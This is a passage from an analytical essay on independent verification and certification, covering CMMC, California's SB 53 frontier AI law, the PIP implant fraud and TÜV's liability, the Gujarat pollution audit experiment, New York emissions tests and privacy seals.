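The department responded by establishing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019, which has three levels. At Level 2, according to SecurityWeek, a company must show that it meets the 110 requirements, either by assessing itself or by using an outside assessor. Level 3 adds 24 requirements and a government assessment. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), the department expected that 35% of its contractors would need an outside assessment at Level 2 and that only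 2% could rely on a self-assessment at that level.

The first phase of the Pentagon's CMMC requirements began on 10 November 2025 and required self-assessments. Outside assessments were to become obligatory for many contractors on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that second phase in July 2026. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) attributes the suspension to government research suggesting that the policy would drive many businesses out of defence work. The estimated cost to small companies was in the billions of dollars.

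There were also too few assessors. In *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, Host (2026) counted around 100 in May, when experts thought the programme needed thousands. A shortage that large means long waits and high fees, and a contractor could lose work because no assessor had been available to check its network.

The department then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses came from contractors, who would have paid for the assessments, so they are better evidence of the cost than of the honesty of self-assessment. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wanted less reliance on assessments that capture a single point in time, a fair concern about networks that change every week.

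Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October. The security requirements never lapsed. Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, notes that the department can still demand self-assessments and that contractors must keep protecting the information. The department also carries out some evaluations itself. These are second-party assessments because the department is the customer, but it has a strong interest in finding the gaps.

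Some contractors are getting certified despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. The survey came from Redspin, which sells these assessments, and its respondents are probably keener on certification than most contractors. They may also expect the requirement to return, in which case the prospect of a check is still influencing them.

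### AI developers write their own rules

In September 2025 California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which the law defines as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computation. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the company explains how it assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as one that kills more than 50 people, and what it will do to reduce the risk.

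A kettle maker declares that it meets a standard that a committee wrote, but under SB 53 the developer writes the requirements itself and judges whether it has met them. It may also change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A company can avoid ever breaking its framework by promising little or promising it vaguely. Responsible Care's pollution code similarly let each company choose its own target.

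Unlike Responsible Care, SB 53 makes it a violation of state law for a developer to ignore the framework it has published or to make a materially false statement about its compliance. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.2% of one year's sales. If the fine were the only consequence, a developer that cared only about money would skip a promised safety test that cost $2 million, even if it were certain to be caught. But a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might do it far more harm than the fine, by driving away customers and staff.

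Someone would still have to find the breach, and outsiders can read the framework but cannot see most of the tests or internal decisions it covers. A third-party evaluator could help. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, reports that legislators added a duty to retain one in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The law now requires developers only to disclose whether they used one. A breach could still come to light without an auditor, because the law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who disclose dangers.

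Most evidence on how AI companies keep their promises comes from an earlier set, the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was about half of the available points, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

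A zero on this scale means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good security that it prefers not to describe, so the low scores do not prove that the companies broke their promises. But without public evidence, it is hard for outsiders to tell a company with excellent security from one with none, and a company that has spent heavily on protecting its weights gets no more credit than one that has only promised to.

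## What a certificate attests and what it leaves out

A certificate from an outside body could give an AI company credit for the money it has spent on protecting its weights, but only if the certifier examined that protection. Some certifiers look only at how a company manages security, such as who is responsible for it and how often the company reviews the risks, so a company with poorly guarded weights could still pass.

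Every certificate's scope consists of the object the certifier examined, the requirements it applied and the period the certificate covers. The object may be a design, a set of finished products, a production process or a management system.

### Four certificates for one kettle

Suppose a kettle has three faults. The maker designed a handle that is too weak, a supplier delivered one bad batch of screws, and after a laboratory approved the kettle, the maker secretly switched to a cheaper plastic that releases harmful chemicals into hot water.

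| Certificate for | What the certifier examines | Weak handle | Bad screws | Secret switch of plastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A design (type examination) | Drawings and a sample kettle | Catches it if the standard has a good handle test | Misses them | Misses it |
| Each unit or batch | Finished kettles, either all of them or a sample | Catches it if the tests strain the handle | Probably catches them | Catches it only if someone analyses the plastic |
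| A production process | How the factory controls parts, assembly and final tests | Misses it, because every kettle matches the bad design | May find that nobody checks incoming screws | May find it in the purchase records |
| A management system | Policies, responsibilities and the handling of complaints | May notice that the company ignores complaints | May notice that the company ignores complaints | Probably misses it |

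A test that pulls on a kettle's handle until it breaks destroys the kettle, so the certifier can run it only on a sample.

A management-system certificate is the least like a certificate for a kettle. The standard behind it sets no performance level, as with the certificates in Responsible Care. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, is one such standard.

### How EU law combines the checks

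*Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) sets out a common set of assessment procedures, called modules, from which EU legislators choose when drafting laws. Module A is the self-declaration that kettle makers use. The other modules give a notified body more to do, and legislators tend to choose from these for hazardous products.

- Modules A1 and A2 add outside checks on the product to the maker's own. A1 involves tests of specific aspects, and A2 involves checks at random intervals. The maker may use its own accredited in-house body instead of a notified body.
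- Module B is type examination. It covers only the design, so the maker must combine it with a module that covers production.
- Module C leaves production to the maker, who must ensure that each product matches the approved type. C1 and C2 add the same product checks as A1 and A2.
- In module D, the notified body assesses the quality system for production. In module E, it assesses only the system for final inspection and testing.
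- In module F, the notified body examines the products themselves, either every one or a statistical sample from each batch.
- Module G covers a single product, such as a machine that an engineering firm builds to order.
- In module H, the notified body assesses a quality system that runs from design to final inspection. H1 adds a separate examination of the design.

Modules D1, E1 and F1 are versions of D, E and F for products that have had no type examination.

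Under modules D, E and H, a notified body can approve a maker's quality system without testing a finished product itself. But the certificate covers more than good paperwork, because the system has to ensure that the products meet the legal requirements.

### What happens after the certificate

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) describes a notified body's duties and powers under a 1993 directive on medical devices. The body had to inspect the maker periodically and give the maker a report. It could also visit unannounced, run tests and demand any information it needed to decide whether the certificate should remain valid.

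Certificates for such devices also expire. A maker that wants to continue selling must apply again, which gives the notified body a reason to carry out a new review. If the body finds before then that the maker no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the maker corrects the problem. It must also inform the national authority.

If a notified body withdraws a certificate that a medical device needs by law, the maker can no longer put the CE mark on new devices, and it cannot sell them in the EU without the mark. The notified body can therefore impose a heavy loss on the maker.

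### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants and sold them worldwide. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, as its notified body. TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

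In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, so PIP also needed a certificate for the design. PIP submitted a design that specified a medical silicone gel from the supplier NuSil. TÜV certified the design for five years on 15 March 2004 and issued a second certificate in May 2009, about ten weeks after the first expired.

By then PIP had for years been filling many of its implants with an unapproved industrial silicone gel, which was cheaper than NuSil's. French criminal investigators dated the start of the fraud to October 2002, the month TÜV renewed its approval of PIP's quality system.

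PIP's staff deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the company's computer records and hid the gel whenever TÜV announced an audit. But they did not falsify the records of NuSil purchases, which fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel, although it made about 20,000 implants that year that should have contained it.

French government inspectors discovered the gel on 16 and 17 March 2010, after the implants had ruptured at an abnormal rate. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and French courts eventually convicted its managers of fraud. France's health ministry recommended that women have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

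PIP sold nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. About 30,000 women in France had them, and more than 18,000 had them removed. Estimates of the number of women with the implants worldwide range from 300,000 to 400,000, and the higher figure comes from a lawyer for the victims. PIP used the industrial gel in only part of its production, so not all of these women received it.

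### What TÜV inspected

TÜV never ordered tests of PIP's implants. It made eight visits to the company between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and announced all of them in advance. In its defence in France, TÜV counted 13 audits, about one every 11.5 months, probably over a longer period.

The same trick worked on all eight visits. When staff know the date and can hide the drums, eight visits are hardly more likely to find the gel than one. If the visits had been independent, each with a 20% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been 83%.

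Hiding the drums did not change the purchase records, though. The courts in Germany and France worked from different accounts of whether TÜV had looked at these. In the German judges' account, TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records. The French appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found that auditors had checked the purchasing department from November 2004 onwards. Some auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

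TÜV replied that the shortage was much harder to spot than it sounds. According to its lawyers, PIP bought seven other NuSil gels as well as the approved one, so an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for the right gel, work out how much the year's implants needed and allow for stock left over from earlier years. This is a fair reason to doubt that a glance at the ledger would have been enough, but it is less convincing for 2004, when PIP ordered none of the approved gel.

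The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) also describes repeated problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, including a complaints database that the auditors could not check. The auditors played these problems down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate.

Some warning signs did not reach TÜV. Its lawyers said that American regulators had refused in 2000 to approve PIP's silicone implants, but that nobody had told TÜV. TÜV also had no legal right to receive the rupture reports sent to health authorities. Even those reports might not have helped. Citing an official French review, TÜV's lawyers said that PIP's rupture rate stayed close to other makers' until late 2009.

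### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have uncovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court thought that certifiers work for the manufacturer and that their purpose is not to protect patients. It also considered announced visits sufficient as long as nothing suggested improper production.

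Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required. The EU court answered in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take "all the steps necessary" to find out whether the certificate should stand. The court reasoned that a duty to withdraw bad certificates would be pointless if a notified body could ignore such evidence.

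The Court also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect the people who use the devices. But it left each country to decide whether those people can claim damages.

German courts continued to side with TÜV. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, the last in September 2023, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

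### The French judgments

French judges disagreed for ten years over whether TÜV was liable. In November 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found that it was and ordered it to pay about 1,700 women an interim €3,400 each while experts assessed their injuries. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found that TÜV was not at fault. By then TÜV had paid €5.8 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that hundreds of women had to pay the money back.

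The Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 decision in October 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeal court. Before that court ruled, the Aix appeal court held TÜV liable in a separate, larger case in February 2021, the first time a French appeal court had done so, according to a statement from the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021). It awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Paris appeal court also found against TÜV in May 2021, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010.

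On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation made the finding of liability final. It agreed that the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly and that TÜV should have responded with an unannounced visit. The judges in Aix had concluded that such a visit would certainly have exposed the fraud, and that asking NuSil about its deliveries would have confirmed it.

The Cour de cassation objected, however, to the starting dates the lower courts had set. The Aix judges had made TÜV pay for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and they thought TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the question of damages in that case to the appeal court in Lyon. In the Paris case, it found the starting date of September 2006 too late, but it reopened that point only for one Bulgarian distributor.

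Individual payments have been modest compared with the value of a safe implant to these women. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported that the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 in early 2023, according to their lawyers. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) describes a January 2024 judgment in favour of 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them from Britain. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists two more Cour de cassation rulings, from January and June 2024.

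Liability gives a certifier its own reason to inspect more carefully, since an extra hour with the purchase records costs very little compared with thousands of damages claims. But the claims could become too large for any certifier to pay. A lawyer for the victims calculated a total of €6 billion, based on €15,000 for each of 400,000 women. Certifiers that face such sums may stop assessing risky products or charge much more to assess them. The German appeal court had a similar worry about extending a certifier's liability to people outside its contract.

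### Did certification fail, or did people misread it?

TÜV Rheinland says that it certified only PIP's quality system, as EU law required, and never tested the implants. It also says that PIP deceived it along with everyone else, and French criminal courts agreed that it was a victim of the fraud. On this view, the certificate was accurate about what it covered, and the public wrongly took the CE mark as a guarantee of the gel inside each implant.

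EU law did not require anyone outside PIP to analyse the gel in finished implants, and a patient could hardly have known that. Batch tests would probably have caught the substituted gel, but PIP's certificates did not depend on them. A notified body could have done all the routine checks the directive required and still missed a careful fraud.

But TÜV describes the scope of its work too narrowly. It had also certified a design that specified NuSil's gel, and it had to make sure that PIP was following the approved quality system. PIP violated that system by secretly filling implants with another gel, so the fraud was within the scope of the certificates. The directive left TÜV to choose how to look for it. The Court of Justice also confirmed that the purpose of a certifier's work is to protect patients, as patients had expected.

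TÜV's account fits the first two years of the fraud fairly well, though NuSil purchases were already falling. From November 2004, the better explanation is that certification failed to do what it was designed to do. The French courts found that the auditors had checked the records containing the anomaly, and TÜV had the power to visit unannounced and withdraw the certificate. The fraud continued for more than five years after that audit.

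Premise 4, that independent verification makes discovery likely, therefore holds only if the checker uses a method that can detect the breach even when the maker is trying to hide it. TÜV had the authority to use such methods but relied on announced visits, which work better against careless firms than dishonest ones. The EU later re-examined its notified bodies, but a new certifier that relied on announced visits might also have missed the gel.

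### Are companies with certified safety systems safer?

PIP is a single case, and it became famous because certification went wrong. Cases in which an auditor's visit prevents an accident rarely reach a court. Injury records from many companies are better evidence of whether companies with management-system certificates generally operate more safely.

OHSAS 18001 was a widely used standard for managing risks to workers, and ISO 45001 has since replaced it. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, asked whether certified workplaces had better safety records. They combined certifiers' anonymised records with the US government's survey of workplace injuries and studied roughly 300 certified workplaces.

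BSI, which sells such certificates, calls the results conclusive proof that the standard is beneficial. Bureau Veritas, another certifier, also presents them as good news. The data are better evidence than a certifier's own testimonials, but "conclusive" is too strong because companies chose whether to seek a certificate, just as chemical companies chose whether to join Responsible Care.

Suppose certified factories have three injuries a year per 100 workers and other factories have four. Certification may have prevented one injury in four, or the safer factories may have been the ones that applied. Comparing each factory before and after certification, alongside similar factories without a certificate, removes only part of this problem, because a new manager may introduce safer machines and apply for a certificate in the same year. Certification can also lead a factory to record minor injuries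 that it used to ignore, which raises its recorded injury rate even if the work is no more dangerous.

Smaller studies have produced weaker results. Among six Iranian companies, three of them certified, injury rates were not significantly lower in the certified years, and only one of the three improved after certification. However, six companies are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. *A study on the impact of management system certification on safety management* surveyed 1,566 workers at eight chemical companies in the Indian state of Kerala. Workers at certified and uncertified companies gave different accounts of how their employers managed safety. But the survey relied on workers' own reports of how safely they behaved, and people may describe their behaviour as safer than accident records would indicate.

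A buyer choosing a supplier may not care why certified factories are safer. If careful companies are more likely to apply, the certificate helps the buyer find them, even if the audits prevent no injuries. A government that wants to reduce injuries needs the audits to change what companies do. If it makes the certificate compulsory, careless companies will apply too, and the certificate will no longer distinguish the careful ones unless the auditors fail the rest.

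## Independence: who chooses and pays the verifier

An auditor that fails a factory may lose the factory's business the next year. The auditor can still be a third party in the ISO/IEC sense, but premise 4 also requires that it have no stake in the result. A verifier that hopes for repeat business has a stake, even if the company it checks doesn't own it.

### Five parts of independence

A verifier can be independent of its client in at least five respects, and it can have any one of them without the others.

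- Ownership: the client does not own or control the verifier. A laboratory can meet this condition and still earn most of its income from one kettle company.
- Payment: someone other than the client pays. If a retailer pays for the tests but the kettle maker picks the laboratory, the laboratory still has a reason to please the maker.
- Selection: someone other than the client chooses the verifier. A regulator could assign laboratories by lot, but if the maker then negotiates the fee, it can offer more for a good report.
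- Other business: the verifier sells the client nothing else. A laboratory that a regulator chooses and pays might still hope to sell the maker advice on its next kettle.
- Publication: the verifier can tell outsiders what it found. If its contract lets only the maker see the report, a bad result may change nothing.

Many verifiers are separately owned but have little other independence from the companies they check. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every third-party audit market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. They worked with a regulator in India to create a market in which it did not.

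### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began to require annual environmental audits of plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

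On paper the rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. In the year before the experiment, it also punished about one plant in ten by having its utilities disconnected.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. So many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

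The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected 233 of them for a new auditing system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
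3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The study calls these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

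Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants under the old system. The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from boiler chimneys, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

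Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that auditors often wrote down an acceptable number without measuring anything. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new system reduced these false reports by about 80% but did not eliminate them. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. The study found that the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

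These figures give a rough estimate of the chance that an auditor would report a violation. Under the old system, about 44% of true readings were above the limit, but auditors reported only about 16% above it. Even if every violation they reported was real, they revealed only about a third of the total. Under the new system, 39% of true readings were above the limit and auditors reported about 33%, so on the same assumption they revealed roughly six violations in every seven.

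About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

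The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Honest auditing changed what plants did mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator used its harshest measures, closure warnings and disconnections, in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

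### One reading under both systems

Suppose a textile mill's boiler emits 148 parts per million of sulphur dioxide, against a limit of 40.

Under the old system, the mill hires an auditor for 24,000 rupees. The auditor writes down 38, perhaps without taking a sample. The mill appears to comply, so the regulator does nothing. If the auditor had written 148, the mill could have hired someone else the next year, and other mills might have avoided that auditor too.

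Under the new system, the auditor receives 45,000 rupees in the first year whatever it reports, and the mill cannot replace the auditor. If the auditor still records a false reading of 38, a college has a one-in-five chance of repeating the reading. If the auditor falsifies one reading at each of ten plants, the chance that a college will repeat at least one of them is 89%.

In the second year a false reading can also reduce the auditor's pay. The scoring formula takes the difference between the auditor's reading and the college's, then divides it by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, which for sulphur dioxide was 108:

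(38 − 148) / 108 ≈ −1.02

A perfect score is zero. Sulphur dioxide is one of three air pollutants, and air counts for half of the total, so this lie moves the overall score by only 0.17. But an auditor that understated every pollutant by as much would score about −1 and probably end up in the lowest pay group, earning 17,500 rupees less per audit than the most accurate auditors.

If the auditor reports a reading of 148, the regulator learns that the mill emits 3.7 times the limit. But the regulator used its harshest measures in less than 40% of cases with readings between two and five times the limit, so the mill's owner might still decide that cleaner equipment is not worth the money.

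### Which reform did the work?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, payment from a central pool, a higher flat fee and back-checks, because all four began together and the study was too small to test each one alone. The accuracy bonus came later. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But all these plants got the bonus at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the two randomly selected groups.

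The reforms probably depend on one another. A fixed fee does not stop a plant from looking for a lenient auditor if the plant can still choose who audits it. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because if nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can accept a generous fee and still invent the numbers.

Premise 4 passes this test, but it applies to fewer verifiers than it first seems to. Gujarat's auditors had a stake in the result as long as plants hired and paid them, so their false reports do not contradict it.

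### New York's garages

New York State has fixed the fee for mandatory car emissions tests but lets drivers choose the garage instead of assigning one. At the time of the study *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), the fee was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages could not compete on price, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should have failed.

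Most of these garages also wanted the driver's repair business. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needed more than $2,200 of servicing and repairs a year, and garages typically kept about half of that kind of revenue as gross margin. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage could therefore lose far more by failing a car than it earned from the test.

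Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They compared pass rates at garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, controlling for the neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of tests ended in failure, so each extra competitor reduced failures by a little over 1%. The effect of the first competitor was about three times as large, and recently opened garages responded most strongly. They estimate that, over the four years, competition led garages to pass at least 39,000 cars that would otherwise have failed.

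Two comparisons make it less likely that cars in areas with many garages passed more often because they were in better condition. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not pass more cars when more garages were nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on the results for cars from 2001 onwards, for which the rules made it harder to hide a fault by clearing the car's computer. But garages do not choose their locations at random, and Bennett and colleagues caution that their results do not definitively prove cause and effect.

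The facilities that tested their own vehicles also had a pass rate about four percentage points lower than public garages, after the same controls. Police cars and utility vans may be used more heavily than family cars, so this does not prove that self-inspection is stricter. But a city mechanic does not lose a customer by failing a van, and that may have mattered more here than who owned the vehicle.

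### Privacy seals and factory audits

Clients can also shop for a certifier when certification is voluntary. In the 2000s, websites could buy a privacy seal from TRUSTe or from BBBOnLine, a programme of the Better Business Bureau. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each form to count the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

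| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy among certified | Untrustworthy among sites without this seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman reports the same result in a later version of the study, *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (2011). He attributes it to adverse selection, meaning that the sites that most need to look honest are the most eager to buy a seal. TRUSTe certified a site belonging to Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without users' consent.

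The BBBOnLine result rests on only three bad sites, and the advantage of BBBOnLine's certified sites over uncertified ones was not statistically significant. But clients paid both certifiers, up to about $8,000 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine, so the source of the money does not explain the difference between them. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on their self-reports. BBBOnLine's stricter programme attracted few members and eventually closed to new applicants.

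TRUSTe (2006) rejected the criticism, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It had a fair point about what the seal covered, because its privacy standards did not forbid sites from sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, measured what users would object to, which was not always what TRUSTe had promised to check. But TRUSTe's record after certification was weak. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years and required no changes in response to 3,416 user complaints.

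Clothing brands and other large buyers use auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

Besides being influenced by payment, auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. Returning auditors may look for the problems they found last time, or they may have become friendly with the managers. An auditor can therefore lose some independence without a financial reason to be lenient.

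Engineering colleges repeated the audits in Gujarat, but nobody repeated these, so a short list of violations could also mean that a factory was in good condition. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run than others. Still, a mistaken pass can be deadly. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, a few weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows had trapped some of the victims.

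### Can reputation keep a verifier honest?

Verifiers can reasonably reply that a certificate is valuable only if people believe it, so a certifier that passes everyone will eventually have nothing to sell. A certifier that thinks ahead should therefore turn away bad clients, even though it loses their fees.

Evidence from Gujarat offers some support for this. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that some auditors there did good work even though the general standard was low. These auditors seemed to earn more, although the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The economists suggest that a plant could use a respected auditor's name to protect itself from the regulator's scrutiny. But cleaner plants may also have been more willing to hire honest auditors.

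For reputation to discipline verifiers, people who rely on a certificate must find out about mistakes and know which verifier made them. They must then stop trusting that verifier, and its clients must leave as a result. The verifier's owners must also care enough about future income to give up fees now. Owners who expect to close or sell the business may prefer to profit from its reputation while they can.

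TRUSTe's history suggests how slowly this can happen. In January 1998 it had 28 certified sites, none of which failed SiteAdvisor's later tests. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% failed. Edelman had no test results from the earlier years, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did later. The figures therefore show a change in TRUSTe's membership more than in any site's conduct. Big, respectable companies had helped give the seal a good reputation. Weak certification can remain profitable for years if some users never learn how reliable a seal is and others learn slowly.

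Verifiers also have a reputation among their clients, and being known as lenient may win them business. A New York driver learns at once whether the car has passed, but the people who breathe its exhaust never find out which garage tested it. Reputation therefore protects people best when they choose the verifier themselves. A retailer can do this by accepting test reports only from laboratories it trusts.

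Having fewer verifiers might help, since each would have more business to lose after a scandal. Bennett and colleagues cite research finding that bond ratings became more generous after a third rating agency entered the market. But Duflo and colleagues note that in the United States, even a highly concentrated market has not kept reports reliable without oversight. Clients with only two or three verifiers to choose from may also find it hard to abandon one that has failed.

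### What the remedies cost

Each remedy deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | The client cannot shop for a lenient verifier | Part of the Gujarat package | The client cannot pick a specialist, and each new verifier must learn its business |
| Pooled, fixed fees | The client cannot pay more for a good report | Part of the Gujarat package; a fixed fee alone did not stop leniency in New York | In Gujarat, 21,000 rupees ($420) per audit above the usual price |
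| Rotation | Verifiers have less time to become friendly with a client | Returning factory auditors report less, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports | The verifier loses what it has learned about the client |
| Re-inspection | A false report is more likely to come to light | Part of the Gujarat package | Roughly 5,200 rupees ($100) per plant |
| Liability | The verifier pays for harm it should have prevented | French courts held TÜV liable over PIP, but only after years of litigation | Higher fees, and fewer firms willing to verify risky products |

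The re-inspection figure is based on the assumptions that inspectors repeat a fifth of the readings and that repeating a reading costs as much as taking it properly the first time, about 26,000 rupees per plant for travel and samples. Part of the extra $420 in fees covered measurements that auditors should already have been making. Duflo and colleagues estimate the gross cost of the whole reform at about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They describe these numbers as far from definitive.

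Rotation is easy to require, but it is a weak safeguard if the client still chooses the replacement, because the next auditor also wants to be hired. Rotating individual auditors makes more sense as a response to overfamiliarity. For complicated work such as auditing a company's accounts, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year at a time, so that it need not relearn the books each year.

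Edelman proposes holding certifiers liable if they fail to take reasonable care. TRUSTe, by contrast, told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates. Like manufacturer liability, certifier liability works only if victims can trace the harm. Edelman also suggests publishing complaints about certified sites, which would cost much less and give people more information for judging reputations.

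India has since adopted one of Gujarat's reforms nationally. Rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025 require environmental auditors to be assigned at random and forbid them to have a financial interest in the project or to check their own earlier work. But another clause allows auditors to carry out audits assigned by a company, and it is unclear how this fits with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire auditors to check their own compliance.

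The rules leave fees to later guidelines. If an assigned auditor could negotiate its own fee, it might demand extra money from a plant for a good report. Gujarat's flat fee removed that risk. Auditors must report violations, but they must also keep project information confidential, and unauthorised disclosure counts as professional misconduct. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

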